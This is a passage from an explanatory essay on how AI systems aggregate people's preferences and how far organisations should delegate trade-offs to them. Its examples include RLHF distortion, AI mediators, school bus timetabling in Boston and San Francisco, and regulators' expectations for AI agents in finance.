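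Pooling people's comparisons can also hide a minority's strong interest. Suppose a food delivery company trains an assistant on comparisons by 100 customers. Ninety slightly prefer a shorter answer without a list of allergens, which is worth 1 unit more to each of them. The other ten have allergies, and the list is worth 50 units to each. Including it would give the ten a total of 500 units and take 90 from the rest. If people choose less consistently when they care less, the ninety might pick the shorter answer only 73% of the time. It would still win 66% of all comparisons, and the assistant would learn to omit the list. The ten would choose the list every time, but they would do so almost as often if it were worth only 5 units to them, so their choices barely show how much it matters. The weights that researchers learned for kidney exchange similarly fail to capture how strongly people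 feel.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated how large such losses can be. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a training method achieves. In the allergen case this ratio is 500/90, or about 5.6. With standard training, the worst-case ratio is at least about β, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. If training must also keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, and people compare an unlucky selection of answers, the ratio can grow exponentially with β or without limit. An alternative method, which looks for a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average, keeps the ratio to at most about β/2. They prove that no method can guarantee a lower ratio using only people's comparisons of answers. These bounds describe the worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

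Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of possible disagreement. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues estimate separate scores for different groups and train the model to serve the worst-off group. This would probably restore the allergen list, but it also lets a small group outweigh everyone else, so somebody has to decide to put the worst-off group first.

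### Missing information and disagreement

The company could also ask customers whether they have allergies, and give the list to those who do. The apparent disagreement was mostly missing information, because the company can give different customers different answers. Even people who must share one outcome sometimes disagree only because they expect different results, as they may about whether to give kidneys to heavy drinkers.

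If everyone agreed on the forecasts and the program knew exactly what each person wanted, a single principal's objective would have few gaps left. The pension fund, for instance, could tell the program about its other 400,000 shares in one sentence. But learning would not settle the conflict between the broker's two clients, who would still both want the same $20,000. They might be persuaded by argument or accept a compromise drafted by an AI system, but then they would have settled the matter themselves. The program could also learn which fund needs the money more, but that would not determine who should get it until somebody with the authority to do so had ruled that need should count.

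## Should AI set the objective?

A school board or a hospital network could hand a decision like that to an AI system. Few organisations have openly done so, but many already use programs to narrow the options, which can make it unclear who made the decision.

### Four levels of delegation

Suppose a district has to choose when three schools start, and each school needs 20 buses. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses. If they start an hour apart, the same 20 buses can serve all three, but some children have to start at 7:30 and others at 9:30. The district could ask a program to:

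- compute the cheapest timetable that meets rules the district has already set;
- show several timetables, with the cost of each and the number of children who would start early;
- recommend one of them;
- choose one with binding effect.

People still decide how to weigh children's sleep against the number of buses if the program only computes or shows timetables, but the program sets that weight if it recommends or chooses one.

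These levels overlap. A program that shows a school board five timetables has already discarded millions of others, and its designers decided which drawbacks to display. If the board approves every recommendation, it may in effect be letting the program choose, or the recommendations may be good. One way to tell which is true is to slip in a few recommendations the board ought to reject and see whether it does.

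### The argument for delegating trade-offs

The case for letting AI recommend or choose rests on five claims:

- a program can estimate what people want;
- it does so better than officials or managers do;
- its judgements are consistent;
- the people affected accept the result;
- somebody notices mistakes and can reverse them.

A recommendation can be useful even if some of these claims are only roughly true, because people can reject it. For a binding choice, the last claim matters most. If mistakes are visible and easy to undo, a district can try a program that is only fairly good.

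Programs can estimate people's aims fairly well when the aims are definite, as with players building houses in Minecraft. The main objection is that many people have no exact trade-off weight for a program to find. A parent who has never had to weigh bus costs against sleep may form a view only when she sees her own child's timetable. Even when everyone has a settled view, Arrow's theorem limits how well any rule can combine their rankings.

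Some people would reject the argument even if all five claims were true. An official who could predict exactly how a town would vote would still have no right to cancel the election. One reply is that a manager or an engineer makes most trade-offs today, and hardly anyone votes on them. A program that estimates what everyone wants might be more democratic than this, though less democratic than asking everyone.

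### A rule designed to win votes

The best evidence that AI can outperform human rule-makers comes from an online investment game that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues reported the results in 2022 in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In the game, four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

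Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three start with 2 coins each and put in both. The pool grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three simple rules divide it very differently:

| How the rule divides the pool | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins put in | 7.5 | 5.0 |

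The poorer players do best under the last rule, but only while the richer player keeps contributing. If she puts in nothing, she ends with her original 10 coins and the others get 3.2 each. Anyone designing a rule to win votes therefore has to anticipate how people will respond to it.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how real players contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, and tested it on new people. The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their own coins they put in, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It won a majority against the standard rules and also beat human referees whom the researchers had trained and rewarded for winning votes.

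This is a success, but the game has only four players, ten rounds and small sums of money. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that a program optimised for majority approval could sacrifice a minority. They, rather than the program, chose votes as the measure of success. The program computed the best rule for that measure, so the experiment mainly supports the lowest level of delegation.

*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) proposes that a mediator should influence which AI agents people deploy against each other, for example by banning some tools or charging for them. In its main example, two people choose agents to negotiate a contract. Without intervention, each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the mediator bans a tool that looks up market prices, one gets 4.62 and the other 3.85. The ban raises the total payoff but leaves one person slightly worse off, so whether it counts as an improvement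 depends on the measure chosen.

Madmon and Tennenholtz call this an improvement because the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second person is slightly worse off. Another pair of agents would give the two people 3.91 and 4.23, so both would gain, although the total would be only 8.14. A mediator that maximises the total would choose the ban, while one that requires both people to gain would choose the other pair. The first person could easily compensate the second for the ban, but somebody would have to make her do so.

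### How consistent are a model's judgements?

Human decisions are a fairly low standard of consistency for AI to meet. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A program that applied one set of weights to every case would remove this variation between underwriters.

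Language models do reasonably well on ordinary tests of consistency. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested several models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. Their answers stayed relatively similar when the researchers reworded a question, translated it or changed its format. But the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, and difficult trade-offs are usually controversial.

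In a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making and advice*, the models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might say "no" when a superintendent asks whether to move a school's start time, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep it.

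Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and a district could easily test a new one by asking each question both ways. A fixed formula would pass that test, but consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement and can make mistakes more harmful. When 100 officials lean in different directions, their errors partly cancel out across a country, whereas 100 districts that use the same model may all fail the same kind of family.

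### AI as a mediator

Instead of choosing for people, a program can help them to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can make a collective decision legitimate. It works as follows:

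1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a draft.
5. People criticise the statement, and the program revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms while keeping the majority's support. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

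The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so 56% is a modest win over fairly weak competition. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The researchers also had to choose the voting rule it uses to combine rankings.

People can agree on a statement without agreeing on a trade-off. A committee might accept that organs should go to the patients in greatest need, with proper regard for how long each will benefit, even if one member wants to give urgency a weight of 0.40 and another wants 0.50. In the earlier case of two patients and one organ, the organ would go to a different patient under each weight.

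Other studies of AI mediators also provide more evidence about communication than about settling conflicts. In an experiment with 1,574 people, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired Americans with opposing views on gun control for online chats. Some received suggestions from a language model for rewording their messages more politely. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but neither side's views on gun policy changed systematically.

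In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues gave a language model and human annotators 50 written disputes. Evaluators who didn't know which responses came from the model rated its choice of intervention as good as or better than the human one in 62% of cases, and its messages as good or better in 84%. The study involved no real disputants, so it couldn't test whether the messages led to lasting settlements. The evidence is therefore fairly encouraging for a program that drafts proposals, but provides little support for one that imposes them.

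### School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

Two American districts have had to balance the cost of buses against children's sleep, with help from some of the same researchers. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin built Boston's program and describe it in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). Their work on bus routes had already saved the district about $5 million a year by removing 50 buses, or roughly $100,000 a bus. At that rate, the 20 extra buses needed to put two of the three schools in the example in the same time slot would cost about $2 million a year.

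Boston wanted later starts for teenagers because doctors link very early starts to lost sleep and poorer health. In December 2017 its school committee unanimously approved changing school start times, and the district then announced a timetable that the program had produced. The share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74% to 6%. But to fit the bus schedule, many elementary schools would have started at about 7:15 or 7:30 and finished early in the afternoon. Parents who would have had to rearrange their jobs and childcare protested, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

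The program seems to have done what the district asked. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union made this point in the *Boston Globe*, arguing that people should hold officials responsible for the priorities they had given it. The committee had approved the aim of later high school starts before families saw who would be worse off. The families of teenagers who would have slept longer had less reason to protest, so the turnout didn't show how everyone affected felt. The old timetable also caused difficulties, but people had already organised their lives around them.

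*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, describes how San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in 2021. The researchers built a program fast enough for officials to explore many timetables. Officials could rule out a school's proposed time and see what the next best timetable would cost. They didn't have to state every goal at the start, because seeing a bad timetable would remind them of a goal they had forgotten. The district then made the decision and explained it to families. The change saves more than $5 million a year, and the researchers regard a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff as evidence that the approach worked.

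The comparison favours showing options over recommending one, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Families in San Francisco were returning from the pandemic's upheaval, and a new California law was about to require later starts for most high schools anyway. The researchers had also learned from Boston's failure. San Francisco's program mainly helped officials, so parents still depended on them to raise parents' concerns.

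### Precise weights and useful vagueness

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that using a program forces policymakers to be explicit about aims they could previously leave vague. A school board can promise low costs, healthy sleep and convenient hours for everyone. Once it has to write an objective function, the board and anyone who reads the formula can see that it can't deliver all three. On this view, some of the anger at algorithms is anger at trade-offs that officials had been making quietly for years.

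When the trade-off is explicit, parents can challenge the weights, and researchers can calculate who would gain if those weights changed. But vagueness also helps people who disagree to live together. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people accept a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. One school board member may support a later start to protect teenagers' health and another to reduce car accidents. If they first had to agree on the value of an hour's sleep, they might never reach a decision.

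A conventional optimiser can't preserve that kind of agreement, because it needs a numerical weight. In practice, the choice is between a weight that people have debated and one that an engineer picked, perhaps without the public hearing about it.

Language models change this somewhat, because they can work from a phrase such as "reasonable start times". A model might then give sleep more weight in one case than in the next without stating either weight. This would restore the flexibility Sunstein values but hide the trade-off again. People could estimate a rough weight by giving the model many invented cases and seeing where its choice changes, as they could with a human official. The district could then publish the estimate and ask for objections.

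### Noticing and reversing mistakes

Boston reversed its mistake within weeks because every family could look up its own child's school start time before the change took effect, and the old timetable was still available. Few of the systems that companies use are as easy to check or replace. In China, delivery riders' time limits tightened over several years, and no single reduction was large enough to make anyone stop the process.

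The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's October survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), gives a mixed picture of how well firms could notice mistakes. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

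Many of these systems also come from outside suppliers. For the most important ones, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only 24% said they deeply understood such systems, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that only a minority had tested plans for leaving their cloud provider. The firms reported all of this themselves, and the regulators warn that the answers don't represent the whole sector. Firms had little reason to make themselves look careless, so the true level of monitoring could well be lower than reported.

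Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University (UNU), argues that AI-designed rules should be used only if mistakes can be reversed. In UNU's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, he proposes that no automated market mechanism should operate at national scale without a compulsory stress test and a named regulator with the power to withdraw it. He contrasts kidney exchanges, which have clear lines of responsibility, with the "automated deniability" of high-frequency markets, where responsibility is so spread out that nobody answers for harm.

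His proposal is sensible, but a regulator can withdraw a mechanism only if something can replace it. Boston, for example, could keep its old timetable. Jonathan Hall imagines human traders leaving a market after a program like Val takes over. Switching off the programs might then leave nobody to trade.

### Who answers for the choice now

Financial firms rarely let AI make consequential decisions alone. DIGIT reports that at most 9% of the firms that completed the British survey used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide on trades by itself. JPMorgan does use a learning program to execute orders, but a person has already decided to buy or sell.

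The survey's figure of 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents doesn't measure how many firms let AI set objectives. The survey defines broad autonomy as starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement at the time, which an agent could do while pursuing a goal that a manager wrote. Conversely, an agent in a "decision support" role may rank customers by weights that nobody at the firm has examined, even if an employee approves each result.

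Checking every action becomes impractical as agents do more. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would need more than 100 checkers. In *Agents of change*, a speech to European central bankers in June, Breeden (2026) said that keeping a *human in the loop*, meaning someone who approves each action, was unlikely to be realistic for everything agents do. She said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and might need more sophisticated arrangements for accountability. She also suggested exploring whether agents' objective functions could include public policy goals, and whether regulators need a way to halt faulty agents across a whole market.

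Seers (2026), in a Reuters report, described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Others at the Bank seem less convinced that the rules need to change. In November, Hall compared AI agents to human agents whose interests differ from their principals', an old problem. Legal 500 reports that he stressed transparency, accountability and compliance with current rules, and didn't call for new regulation.

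Hong Kong's securities regulator takes a similar position to Breeden on human approval. It surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in the summer of 2026, and 30% were already using AI agents. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, the regulator wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, and doesn't require a person to approve every output or action. This seems more workable than requiring approval every time. A firm could let an agent reschedule meetings freely, cap the size of its payments, and require a person to approve any change to its objective.

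In October 2026, the British regulators of competition, finance, data protection and communications said jointly that an AI agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the regulator's expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the system, and must show that they understand how much autonomy it has and what risks it creates.

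That gives managers a reason to care about the objective, but it works best when someone can trace harm to one firm. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July 2026, expects risks to shift from harm within single firms towards harm across the system as AI moves from recommending to acting. If ten trading programs each follow a lawful objective and together make a crash worse, each of the ten managers can truthfully say that their program did what they approved.

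The European Union's 2024 platform work directive sets more specific rules for platform workers, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a person to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and have a person review them. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. They also may not use those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This ban could apply to delivery time limits as tight as those in China.

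These rules give workers more say over what a program does to them, and a platform that has to evaluate the program's effects may discover harms that its objective leaves out. But the company still writes the formula that matches riders with drivers. The directive lets a driver challenge the closure of her account, but it gives her no vote on how much her waiting time should count against a passenger's.
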